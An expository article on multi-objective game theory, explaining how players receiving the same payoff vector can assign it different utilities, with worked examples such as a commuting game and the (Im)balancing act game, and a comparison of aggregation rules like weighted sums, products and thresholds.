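# Multi-objective payoffs in games: why the same payoff vector can have different utilities for different players

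## Games whose payoffs have several parts

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. In the usual textbook game, every outcome gives each player a single number, the payoff, which the player wants to be as high as possible. In a multi-objective game, each player instead receives a list of numbers, one for each objective, such as money or time. A list can be harder to judge than a single number, and two players who receive the same list may disagree about how good it is.

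### Players, strategies and equilibrium

A finite game has a set of players, each with a finite set of actions and a payoff function. An action profile consists of one action for each player, and each payoff function assigns a number to every profile. A two-player game fits in a table, where one player chooses the row and the other chooses the column.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In the version used in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022), each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is better for either player whatever the other does, since 0 beats −1 and −2 beats −3.

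A player who picks one action for certain plays a pure strategy. A player can also randomise, giving each action a probability and letting chance choose, and this is a mixed strategy. The payoff from a mixed strategy is an expectation: take every action profile, multiply the player's payoff there by the probability that play ends up there, and add the results. Players randomise independently, so the probability of a profile is the product of the probabilities of the actions in it. Where sⱼ(aⱼ) is the probability with which player j takes action aⱼ, player i's expected payoff is

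pᵢ(s) = Σ pᵢ(a) × s₁(a₁) × … × sₙ(aₙ),

with the sum running over all action profiles a.

A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give the player a higher expected payoff against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, even though both players would do better if both cooperated.

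Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and Player 1 wins a dollar from Player 2 if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. Whichever sides they show, one player would have done better by showing the other side. If both show heads half the time, neither can improve on an expected payoff of zero, so that pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proves that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. The proof uses the fact that a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities. Moving a tenth of the probability from one action to another changes the payoff by the same amount wherever the player starts, so no mixture can beat the best single action in it.

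### From a number to a vector

The formal change needed for several objectives is small. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, define a finite multi-objective game as a triple (N, A, p):

- N is a finite set of n players, with n at least 2.
- A = A₁ × … × Aₙ is the set of action profiles, where Aᵢ is the finite set of actions open to player i.
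- p = (p₁, …, pₙ) lists the payoff functions, and each pᵢ takes an action profile to a vector in ℝᵈ, where d, the number of objectives, is at least 2.

A multi-objective game differs from an ordinary game only in that each player's payoff is a vector in ℝᵈ rather than a number in ℝ. The idea goes back to work by Blackwell and by Shapley in the 1950s.

The triple does not specify how anyone values the vectors. *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (2023) restates the definition and adds a known utility function for each player as a further assumption, which keeps the game separate from the players' trade-offs. This separation matters because the same triple can describe a situation whose players want very different things.

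The term "payoff vector" has two meanings. In many textbooks it is the list of what *all* the players get, with one number per player. LibreTexts' *Game Matrices and Payoff Vectors* and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* both use it this way. The LibreTexts example is the pair (1, −1) in matching pennies, where both coins show heads and one player wins a dollar from the other. In the literature on multi-objective games, and from here on, a payoff vector is what *one* player receives, with one number per objective. A two-player game with two objectives therefore has two payoff vectors, or four numbers, in every cell of its table.

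In a game with several objectives, "payoff" and "utility" mean different things. The payoff vector lists what a player gets, such as an amount of money and a number of minutes, and the utility is how much that vector is worth to the player. With a single objective, game theorists mostly use the two words interchangeably, as Rădulescu and colleagues point out, and Nash remarked that payoffs should be in utility units.

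### Two commuters, a taxi and a train

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) introduces the subject with a small game about commuting. Two commuters, X and Y, travel from the same place to the same destination, and each chooses a taxi or a train. The taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, while the train costs 5 and takes 30 minutes. If both choose the taxi, they split the fare. If both choose the train, they each pay the full fare.

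A commuter prefers lower cost and less travel time, so the payoff vectors below have the form (minus cost, minus minutes). The minus signs keep the convention that higher payoffs are better.

| | Y takes a taxi | Y takes the train |
|---|---|---|
| **X takes a taxi** | X: (−10, −10); Y: (−10, −10) | X: (−20, −10); Y: (−5, −30) |
| **X takes the train** | X: (−5, −30); Y: (−20, −10) | X: (−5, −30); Y: (−5, −30) |

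The payoff table alone isn't enough to determine whether sharing a taxi or both taking the train is a Nash equilibrium. If both commuters are in the shared taxi and X switches to the train, X's vector changes from (−10, −10) to (−5, −30), which saves 5 but adds 20 minutes. If both are on the train and X switches to a taxi, X arrives 20 minutes sooner but pays 15 more. Whether either switch is a gain depends on what 20 minutes are worth to X, which the table doesn't include.

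Comparing the two commuters with each other is no easier. If X rides alone in a taxi and Y takes the train, X spends four times as much as Y but travels for a third of the time. We can't say which of them did better without deciding how much money a minute of travel time is worth.

One comparison in the game doesn't depend on how a player trades money against time. A shared taxi costs less than a taxi alone and takes no longer, so (−10, −10) is better than (−20, −10) for anyone who dislikes spending money. This is an example of Pareto dominance. One vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The train is the cheapest and slowest of the three options, so its vector neither dominates nor is dominated by either taxi vector.

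Dominance gives the commuters little help in deciding how to travel. X cannot choose between a shared taxi and a taxi alone, because Y's choice decides which one X gets. Once Y's action is fixed, X can choose only between a taxi and the train, and dominance does not rank those two options.

Ranking one payoff vector above another because it is higher in every objective assumes that the player's utility rises with each objective. A commuter who likes a long train ride because it gives them time to read, for example, would not count saved minutes as a gain. Decision theorists often make this assumption. Ropke and colleagues call it reasonable but do not adopt it, since none of their results need it.

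### Ranking the vectors

The commuting game lacks a preference ordering for each commuter, meaning a ranking of the payoff vectors from worse to better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds such orderings from the relation "at least as good as" and two conditions on it. Completeness requires that of any two options, the person finds one at least as good as the other. It allows indifference, which is finding each at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

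Pareto dominance is transitive but far from complete. In the commuting game it ranks one pair of vectors and leaves the other two pairs unranked. A commuter with a full ranking has to fill the gaps, and if we set ties aside there are three ways to do it that respect dominance:

- train, then shared taxi, then taxi alone;
- shared taxi, then train, then taxi alone;
- shared taxi, then taxi alone, then train.

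The top ranking suits someone short of money, and the bottom one suits someone short of time. A commuter with the middle ranking will pay 5 but not 15 to save 20 minutes.

A utility function represents a person's preferences if it gives one option a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it, and gives two options the same number exactly when the person is indifferent between them. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Any rule that preserves the order can assign the numbers, and the most common is a weighted sum of the objectives.

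Both conditions have critics. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. A person might find B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefer A to C. Starting with A, this person will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then give up C plus a little money to get A back. They now have A again but less money, and someone could repeat the cycle.

Completeness is harder to defend, at least when the options differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, where a person may reasonably have no view about which is better. Whether preferences are complete depends partly on what a preference is. For economists who identify preference with choice, completeness follows automatically, because a commuter at the kerb will end up in one vehicle or the other. Most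 philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person can choose without having made that judgement. This can happen when the components of a payoff vector differ in kind, and a player with gaps in their ranking has no utility function in the sense just given.

### Utilities that only rank, and utilities that measure

We can represent the preferences of the commuter with the middle ranking by assigning 3 to the shared taxi, 2 to the train and 1 to the taxi alone. The numbers 9, 2 and 1 would represent the ranking just as well, and so would 3, 2 and −9. A utility function of this kind is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters, so the 3 and the 1 do not imply that the commuter likes the shared taxi three times as much as the taxi alone.

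Ordinal utilities are enough for finding equilibria in pure strategies, where a player only has to know which of two outcomes is better. They are not enough for mixed strategies, as *Ordinal Payoffs* (2005), a glossary entry on gametheory.net, notes. In the commuting game, suppose Y tosses a coin to choose between taxi and train. If X takes a taxi, X is equally likely to share it or ride alone; if X takes the train, X gets the train vector for certain. Suppose X's utilities are 3 for the better taxi outcome, 2 for the train and 1 for the worse taxi outcome. The taxi then has an expected utility of 2, the same as the train. If the utilities are instead 9, 2 and 1, the taxi's expected utility is 5, and X should take it. If they are 3, 2 and −9, it is −3, and X should take the train. All three sets of utilities represent the same ranking, so the ranking alone cannot determine what X should do.

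X needs a cardinal utility function, which is one whose differences can be compared in size. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the book that founded game theory, showed how to derive one from a person's choices among gambles. We set the utility of the taxi alone at 0 and that of the shared taxi at 1. We then offer X a lottery between the two and raise the chance of the shared taxi until X is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip by train. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, the train has utility 3/4.

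Taking a taxi in this game is itself a lottery of the kind used to measure utility, and Y's strategy sets the odds. If X's train utility is 3/4, X should take a taxi only if Y is more than 75% likely to do the same. Another commuter might rank the three vectors in the same order but have a train utility of 1/4. If Y decides by tossing a coin, this commuter should take a taxi, while X should take the train.

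The zero and unit of a cardinal utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If u is a cardinal utility function for someone's preferences, then so is a × u + b for any positive a and any b. Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 turns X's utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 into 1, 4 and 5 without changing X's choices.

All this assumes that people judge a gamble by its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what the assumption amounts to. A person's preferences over lotteries fit it exactly when they are complete and transitive and also satisfy two more conditions:

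- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then it stays so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option.

Many people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a small risk of death, even though they would say that no odds could make them risk their lives for $10. This suggests that continuity may hold even when one of the outcomes is death.

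Independence faces a more serious problem, which the French economist Maurice Allais illustrated with an example published in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, where both gambles otherwise pay nothing. Let u($0) = 0. An expected-utility maximiser prefers the certain $2,400 only if 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and prefers the 33% chance of $2,500 only if the reverse is true. No utility function can satisfy both conditions. The expected-payoff formula therefore misdescribes what people who make both choices want, and Nash's theorem doesn't cover them because it assumes that players maximise expected payoff.

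Cardinal utilities can't be compared across players without a further assumption, because each player's scale has its own zero and unit. Two players can agree on every ranking and every gamble even if one loves the best option and the other finds it only the least bad. So if the shared taxi has a utility of 5 for X and 1 for Y, that alone is no evidence that they disagree, and rescaling Y's utilities can remove the difference. A difference between them matters to the game only if it affects what they would choose, for example if one would pay 15 to save 20 minutes and the other would not, or if one would gamble on a shared taxi at odds the other would refuse.

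## Why the same vector is worth different amounts to different players

Suppose X and Y share the taxi. Each pays 10 and travels for 10 minutes, so both receive the payoff vector (−10, −10). If X is short of time and Y is short of money, X likes this outcome best of the three, while Y would rather be on the train. Neither is mistaken, because they weigh time and money differently.

The argument behind the example has three premises:

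1. A player's payoff vector lists what the player receives, measured objective by objective.
2. A player's utility function represents how that player ranks such vectors, and gambles over them.
3. What a player receives does not determine how the player ranks it.

Two players can therefore receive the same payoff vector and assign it different utilities. The first two premises are definitions, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute the third.

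The standard theory of rational choice strongly supports the third premise. *An introduction to game theory* (Osborne, 2002) presents the theory as placing no restriction on what a person likes. A person is rational if their choices from different sets of options are consistent with one another, so a rational person may care about speed, money or somebody else's welfare. Players who always want more of every objective must agree when one vector dominates another, but they can rank any other pair differently.

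The premise fails when the objectives are resources for sale on an open market, a case Rădulescu and colleagues discuss in their survey. If a crate of apples sells for twice as much as a crate of pears, even a player who hates apples should prefer the apples, since they can sell them and buy two crates of pears. Players who can trade freely at the same prices will all rank vectors by market value, whatever their tastes. The commuters can't do this with travel time, because Y can't sell 20 saved minutes to X.

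The same payoff vector can have different utilities for different players, but it doesn't have to. How much real people differ is an empirical question.

### A game with equal payoffs and opposite interests

Rădulescu and colleagues constructed a small game in which the disagreement is total, and called it the (Im)balancing act game. Two players each choose left (L), middle (M) or right (R). There are two objectives, and in every cell both players receive the same vector:

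| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Player 1: M** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Player 1: R** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Each cell contains a payoff vector (x, y). Player 1's utility function is u₁ = x² + y², and Player 2's is u₂ = x × y. When the total x + y is fixed, Player 1 wants all of it in one objective and does not care which, because squaring favours large amounts. Player 2 wants an even split, because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

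| Vector | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) or (0, 4) | 16 | 0 |
| (3, 1) or (1, 3) | 10 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 |

Player 2's ranking is Player 1's turned upside down. The reason is that x + y = 4 in every cell. Squaring both sides gives

16 = x² + y² + 2xy = u₁ + 2u₂,

and therefore u₁ = 16 − 2u₂. Whatever raises Player 2's utility lowers Player 1's. Two players who receive identical vectors in all nine cells have no interest in common.

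As long as the amounts are not negative, neither utility function ever falls when one of the objectives rises. The players can still disagree so completely because x + y is always 4, so no vector in the table dominates another. Someone who valued each vector by that sum would be indifferent between all nine outcomes.

The players also disagree about gambles, which does not follow from their reversed rankings alone. Suppose Player 1 chooses L. Player 2 can choose M, which gives (3, 1), or toss a coin between L and R, which gives (4, 0) or (2, 2) with equal chances. Player 1's expected utility is 12 from the coin toss and 10 from M, so Player 1 prefers the coin toss. Player 2's expected utility is 2 from the coin toss and 3 from M, so Player 2 prefers M. If Player 2's utility for (3, 1) were 1 instead of 3, Player 2 would still rank the vectors in the reverse of Player 1's order, but would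 also prefer the coin toss, by 2 to 1.

*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) states exactly when this cannot happen. It calls a two-player game adversarial if, whenever one player finds one pair of strategies, pure or mixed, at least as good as another, the other player finds it at most as good. For players who maximise expected utility, the paper proves that a game is adversarial exactly when u₂ = −a × u₁ + b for some positive a and some b. In the (Im)balancing act game, a is 1/2 and b is 8. Game theorists had assumed a result of this kind since the 1950s, but Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found no proof of it and gave two for finite games in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009).

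The theorem also implies that an adversarial game can be turned into a zero-sum game by changing the scale of the players' utilities so that they add up to zero in every cell. Here, subtracting 8 from Player 1's utilities turns 16, 10 and 8 into 8, 2 and 0. Doubling Player 2's utilities and then subtracting 8 turns 0, 3 and 4 into −8, −2 and 0. This does not determine whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, which depends on how players who randomise apply their utility functions.

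### Different rankings, different scales, different vectors

If players 1 and 2 were each offered a choice between (4, 0) and (2, 2), one would choose (4, 0) and the other would choose (2, 2).

Players whose utilities differ only in scale don't differ in this sense. A player with utility 10u₁ + 3 assigns 163, 103 and 83 to the vectors that Player 1 values at 16, 10 and 8, but makes the same choices, so replacing Player 1 with this player would not change the game.

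How far can one go in altering the numbers without altering the game? Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, considers rules that replace each of a player's utilities with a new number. The replacement may depend on the cell, but not on the utilities in other cells. Two operations are always safe:

- multiplying all of a player's utilities by the same positive number;
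- adding a constant that may vary with the *other* players' actions, but not with the player's own.

Tewolde proves that no other rule of this form leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged in every game, though a different rule may leave them unchanged in a particular game.

Adding a constant that depends on the other players' actions can change a player's ranking of the cells. If Player 1 gets an extra 10 whenever Player 2 chooses R, Player 1 values (2, 2) in the top right cell at 18 and (4, 0) in the top left cell at 16, which reverses their order. But Player 1 can't choose the column, and the differences between rows within each column stay the same, so Player 1's best responses don't change. Two players can therefore have different preferences and still play a particular game the same way. Their choices would differ if they could choose between the two cells directly.

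Utilities can also differ because the players receive different vectors, even if they agree about what everything is worth. Suppose both commuters count a minute of travel as equal to a cost of 0.5, so each one's utility is −cost − 0.5 × minutes. If X rides alone in a taxi and Y takes the train, X's utility is −25 and Y's is −20. If they swapped trips, X's utility would be −20 and Y's would be −25.

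This case needs separate treatment because conflict can come from either the payoffs or the players' valuations of them. In matching pennies, both players may value a dollar in the same way, but they are in conflict because one wins the dollar that the other loses. In the (Im)balancing act game, both players receive the same payoff vector, so the conflict comes entirely from how they value it. Resolving the conflict would therefore require a different approach in each game. Giving both players a prize at the end might help in matching pennies, where they want the same thing. In the (Im)balancing act game, any new vector on offer would have to appeal to both players' tastes.

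### Comparing one player's numbers with another's

Player 1's utility in the (Im)balancing act game goes up to 16, and Player 2's never goes above 4. The two scales are arbitrary, as with the commuters' utilities, so this difference doesn't mean that Player 1 benefits more from the game.

Abram Demski illustrates this with matching pennies in *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, so their utilities add up to 1 in every outcome. Multiplying Alice's utilities by 100 makes the total 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob wins, but the game is the same. Subtracting 1 from Alice's original utilities, so that she gets 0 for winning and −1 for losing, doesn't change the game either. It seems unfair, because Alice can only lose and Bob can only gain, only if we read utilities as money changing hands.

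Adding utilities together has practical consequences if someone uses the total to make a decision. Imagine an arbitrator who must pick one cell of the (Im)balancing act game for both players, and who picks the one with the highest total utility:

| Vector | Total with the original numbers | Total with Player 2's numbers × 10 | Total with both scales running from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) or (0, 4) | 16 | 16 | 1 |
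| (3, 1) or (1, 3) | 13 | 40 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 12 | 48 | 1 |

With the original numbers, the arbitrator picks one of the lopsided vectors, which Player 1 prefers. Multiplying Player 2's utilities by 10 makes the arbitrator pick the even split, which Player 2 prefers. If each player's worst outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1, all the totals are equal, so the arbitrator has no reason to prefer any cell. The players' preferences are the same in all three columns, so observing their choices could not show which column is right.

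The arbitrator therefore needs an assumption about how one player's utility compares with the other's. One option is to scale each player's utilities from 0 to 1. This assumes that the gap between best and worst outcomes matters equally to everyone, which is hard to believe if one player is desperate and the other is nearly indifferent. There may be good moral reasons for choosing one assumption over another, but they don't come from the theory of utility described so far. Finding a Nash equilibrium requires no such assumption, because each player compares only their own utilities.

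### Shared payoffs, individual payoffs and whose utility counts

The arbitrator has a different task from the players, though all three face the same table. Rădulescu and colleagues sort multi-objective problems by whether the players receive the same vector and by whose utility the solution should serve.

The main example is a group of friends choosing a holiday, who each leave the decision to a software agent. The friends agree on four objectives: low cost, a short distance from the hotel to the beach, many hours of sun, and many museums and other places of cultural interest within 20 kilometres. They all go on the same trip, so they receive the same payoff vector. But one friend may care mostly about the beach and another about the museums, which makes the decision hard.

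The players in this example share the same payoff vector. In other games, such as the commuting game, each player has an individual one. The survey also distinguishes three kinds of utility: team utility, where everyone serves a single interest; individual utility, where each player pursues their own interest; and social-choice utility, where someone wants an outcome that is good for the whole group.

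| | Team utility | Individual utility | Social-choice utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared payoffs** | Employees of one company work towards its goals | Each friend wants the holiday that suits them best | An outsider wants a holiday that is fair to all the friends |
| **Individual payoffs** | Ruled out as unrealistic | Each commuter wants the best trip for themselves | The designer of an auction wants a good result for everyone involved |

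With shared payoffs and team utility, one decision-maker could in principle choose every player's actions, but this is hard in practice because the number of combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of players. With individual utility, the solution has to be an equilibrium that no player wants to leave, or an agreement that binds everyone. With social-choice utility, the usual approach is to design rules and payments that give players no incentive to lie about their preferences.

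The survey leaves out the combination of individual payoffs and team utility on the grounds that players who receive different vectors have different utilities even if they all use the same utility function. That seems right for people who each care about their own vector. It fits less well with a company whose branches have separate results but whose managers care only about the total, although one could treat that total as a social-choice utility.

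If more of each objective is better for everyone, players who share a payoff vector will agree on some choices. The friends, for example, will all reject a hotel that is more expensive, farther from the beach and less sunny than another, and no closer to any museums. Players with individual payoffs may not agree even on rejecting a dominated outcome, because it may be dominated for one player but not for another. In the commuting game, suppose X is in a taxi and Y switches from the train to join X. The new vector dominates the old one for X, but neither vector dominates the other for Y, who pays 5 more and saves 20 minutes.

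Whether payoffs are shared or individual depends partly on how one describes the game. The survey mentions a special case with one objective for each player, in which everyone receives the whole vector but values only their own entry. Matching pennies can be described this way. When both coins show heads, both players receive the vector (1, −1), but one values only the first number and the other only the second. The conflict between them, previously described as receiving different payoffs, is now described as valuing the same payoff differently.

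Writing the game this way can represent players who care about each other. In an exercise by Osborne, one person values a unit of their own income as much as two units of another person's. If the first number is their own income, this person finds (1, 4) and (3, 0) equally good and (2, 1) worse than either. A selfish person would rank (3, 0) first and (1, 4) last. A table that listed only a person's own income could not represent this difference.

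### The objection that payoffs already are utilities

A game theorist might object that two players can't value the same payoff differently. In standard game theory, the payoffs in the table *are* the players' utilities, and they already reflect everything the players care about. If two players value an outcome differently, they have different payoffs there. On this view, the players in the (Im)balancing act game had different payoffs all along, such as 16 and 0 in one cell and 10 and 3 in another.

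The economist Ken Binmore holds a strict version of this view, which *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) examines in detail. Binmore separates modelling a game, which includes working out the payoffs, from analysing it, which means deriving what the players will do. In his view, every motive belongs in the payoffs from the start. An analyst who predicts that players will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma out of sympathy for each other has changed the game partway through the analysis, because sympathy would have changed the payoffs.

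Much of this objection is right. Nash's theorem applies to players who maximise the expected value of the numbers in the table, and people do not in general maximise expected minutes or expected money. An analyst who puts raw amounts into the table and looks for equilibria may be solving a different game from the one the players are playing. The objection is also right that "same payoff, different utility" is a contradiction if "payoff" means utility. The argument at the start of this section avoids the contradiction because its first premise is about what players receive.

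Binmore goes further and defines payoffs by choices, so that one option has a higher payoff than another if the player chooses it when both are available. If this were correct, a valuation of outcomes would have little left to explain. Lehtinen accepts the separation of modelling from analysis but rejects this definition. A player in a game chooses between strategies without knowing what the others will do, and never chooses between every pair of outcomes. An observer sees only the strategies that the players use. Their choices in the game therefore can't define all the payoffs, and Lehtinen concludes that payoffs represent preferences the players already have. We can then ask what those preferences are about, and in a multi-objective game they are about the vectors.

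Keeping the vectors separate from the utilities is useful mainly because analysts usually know much more about outcomes than about preferences. In the commuting game, anyone can look up the fares and travel times, but analysts have to guess how much X values 20 minutes until someone asks X or watches what X does. If the table contains only utilities, analysts can't tell from a wrong prediction whether the guess or the theory of equilibrium was wrong.

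*Testing game theory* (Weibull, 2000) uses a simplified ultimatum game to explain how experimenters have run into this problem. A proposer can split a sum of money 50/50, which the responder has to accept, or propose to keep 90%. The responder can accept the 90/10 split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Early researchers assumed that people care only about their own money. If so, a responder would accept 10%, and a proposer who expected this would propose to keep 90%. But in experiments with ultimatum games, many proposers offered far more than 10% and many responders rejected small shares. Researchers took this as evidence against equilibrium theory.

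Weibull argues that the experiments refuted only a combination of hypotheses, including the assumption about preferences. Ignoring ties, each player can rank the three possible results in six ways, so the same rules and sums of money correspond to 36 different games. If the responder would rather have nothing than accept 10%, and the proposer knows it, the theory predicts the 50/50 split. A researcher who records the money separately from the preferences can at least see which hypothesis to doubt.

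*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar advantage when people have to judge a machine's decision. In its example, a robot has broken a vase. If the robot's designers gave it a single number to maximise, they may learn only that swerving would have lowered that number by 3.451. If they gave it separate objectives, they might learn that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but would have raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point. They can then ask whether the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, which is an error about outcomes, or whether such a small risk was worth taking to save the vase, which is a question of utility.

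Outcomes and preferences also change independently. If the train fare rises, the analyst can correct one entry in the vectors and keep the same utility functions. If Y gets a better-paid job and starts to value time more, only Y's utility function needs revising. The equilibria may change in either case. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) points out that strategies that form an equilibrium under one set of utility functions may not do so under another.

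These advantages mostly disappear when the utility functions are known and fixed and players apply them to each outcome separately. The analyst can then replace every vector with its utility and study the result as an ordinary game, as proposed in the objection.

The separation doesn't remove every difficulty. A utility function defined on vectors gives a player the same utility for equal vectors, however they came about. Weibull cites experiments by Falk and colleagues in which how often responders rejected an offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. A responder may accept 10% from a proposer who had no better option and refuse the same 10% from one who did. The money is the same in both cases, so no utility function of the money alone can describe this responder. The analyst could add another objective, such as how fairly the proposer behaved. But people may disagree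 about what was fair, and measuring that objective would then involve the kind of judgement that the utility function was supposed to contain.

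## Ways of turning a payoff vector into a utility

Every utility function on payoff vectors has to combine the objectives in some way. Researchers call the form it takes, such as a weighted sum or a product, an aggregation rule or a scalarisation. To compare the main rules, suppose a player must pick one of three vectors, where the first number is dollars saved and the second is hours saved:

*a* = (9, 1), *b* = (5, 4), *c* = (2, 8).

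None of them dominates another, because more dollars always come with fewer hours. This is a common situation. Keeney and Raiffa, in *Tradeoffs under Certainty*, observe that dominance may eliminate a few options but that a person generally can't maximise several objectives at once. What the player picks then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Utility of (x, y) | *a* | *b* | *c* | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
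| Weighted sum, dollars count double | 2x + y | 19 | 14 | 12 | *a* |
| Weighted sum, hours count double | x + 2y | 11 | 13 | 18 | *c* |
| Product | x × y | 9 | 20 | 16 | *b* |
| Sum of squares | x² + y² | 82 | 41 | 68 | *a* |
| Minimum | min(x, y) | 1 | 4 | 2 | *b* |
| Largest shortfall from (9, 8) | −max(9 − x, 8 − y) | −7 | −4 | −7 | *b* |
| Threshold of 3 hours | x if y ≥ 3, otherwise x − 10 | −1 | 5 | 2 | *b* |
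| Lexicographic, dollars first | (a ranking only) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | *a* |
| Lexicographic, hours first | (a ranking only) | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | *c* |

Each vector is some player's favourite, although none of these players would mind having more money or more time.

### Weighted sums

A player with a weighted sum has the utility function

u(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y.

Hayes and colleagues define each weight as the amount that one more unit of the objective adds to the player's utility. If a dollar has twice the weight of an hour of free time, it is worth two hours, even to a player with plenty of dollars and hardly any free time.

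That constant rate of exchange is a strong assumption. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, imagine someone who prefers three pairs of trousers and no jackets to three jackets and no trousers. If this person's utility were a weighted sum, trousers would have the larger weight, so the person would also prefer six pairs of trousers and no jackets to three of each, although someone might reasonably prefer three of each.

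A player who uses a weighted sum with nonnegative weights never ranks *b* first. Compared with *a*, *b* offers 3 more hours but 4 fewer dollars, so the player prefers *b* only if 3w₂ > 4w₁, which requires an hour to weigh more than a dollar. Compared with *c*, *b* offers 3 more dollars but 4 fewer hours, so the player prefers *b* only if 3w₁ > 4w₂, which requires the opposite.

The point (5, 5) lies on the straight line from *a* to *c* and equals three sevenths of *a* plus four sevenths of *c*. Its weighted sum is therefore three sevenths of the weighted sum of *a* plus four sevenths of that of *c*, which lies between the two. Since (5, 5) dominates *b*, it has a higher weighted sum than *b*, so at least one of *a* and *c* must as well.

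Hayes and colleagues distinguish the Pareto front, which contains every option that no other option dominates, from the convex hull, which contains only the options that maximize some weighted sum of the objectives. Here *b* is on the Pareto front but not on the convex hull, so an analyst who tried every pair of weights to find the options a player might want would miss it.

### Products, minimums and squares

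With the product, u(x, y) = x × y, an extra hour adds as much utility as the player has dollars. At *a*, an extra hour adds 9 and an extra dollar adds 1, while at *c* they add 2 and 8. The player gains more from an extra unit of whichever objective they have less of, which is why *b* has the highest utility. Ropke and colleagues use a product for an athlete who wants to balance cardiovascular fitness and strength, and p₁² + p₂ for a neighbour who mostly wants to run.

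Raising one objective to a higher power makes it count for more. A player with utility x³ × y values the three vectors at 729, 500 and 64, and so picks *a*. Economists call these Cobb–Douglas functions.

The minimum is more extreme than the product because only the scarcer amount counts, as with left and right shoes. A closely related player sets a target for each objective and tries to make the largest shortfall as small as possible. If the target is the best available amount of each objective, (9, 8), then *a* falls 7 hours short, *c* falls 7 dollars short, and *b* falls 4 short on both, so the player picks *b*. With a target of (9, 2), the same player would pick *a*, which misses it by only one hour. Adding the shortfalls from (9, 8) instead gives 7 for *a*, 8 for *b* and 7 for *c*. This puts *b* last, because ranking by the sum of these shortfalls is equivalent to ranking by a weighted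 sum of the payoffs. A player who minimised the *distance* to a target would also count overshooting it as a loss, which makes little sense for savings.

The sum of squares favours lopsided vectors, as it did in the (Im)balancing act game, and ranks *b* last.

The blend (5, 5) separates these tastes. Its product is 25, higher than for *a* or *c*. Its sum of squares is 50, lower than for either. Its plain sum is 10, the same as for both. Mathematicians call a utility function quasiconcave if a blend of two vectors is never worse than the worse of them:

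u(λv + (1 − λ)w) ≥ min{u(v), u(w)} for every λ between 0 and 1.

A function is quasiconvex if a blend of two vectors is never better than the better of the two. For nonnegative amounts, the product and the minimum are quasiconcave, the sum of squares is quasiconvex, and a weighted sum is both. Quasiconcavity is the usual way to express a preference for balance, and Ropke and colleagues rely on it to prove that equilibria exist when players judge average payoffs. But a player with a quasiconcave utility function doesn't always pick the most even vector. For example, a player with the utility function x³ × y, which is also quasiconcave, picks *a*.

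### Thresholds, and whether more is better

Some players must meet a requirement before anything else counts. The player in the table needs 3 hours and then wants as many dollars as possible. A player who needed 5 hours would pick *c*, and one who needed only 1 would pick *a*. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a commuter who must stay within a monthly travel budget and be on time at least 75% of the time.

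The penalty of 10 for missing the threshold makes it a strict requirement because no two vectors differ by that many dollars. With a smaller penalty, the player may choose to miss the threshold to get more dollars. If the penalty is only 3, the utilities are 6, 5 and 2, and the player picks *a* despite the penalty. A commuter whose employer fines late arrivals, an example from Hayes and colleagues, could reason this way.

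Threshold players don't fit either description of balance. With the penalty at 10, the blend (5, 5) is better than both *a* and *c*. But the midpoint between (0, 3) and (9, 0) is (4.5, 1.5), which misses the threshold. Its utility is −5.5, which is lower than the original vectors' utilities of 0 and −1.

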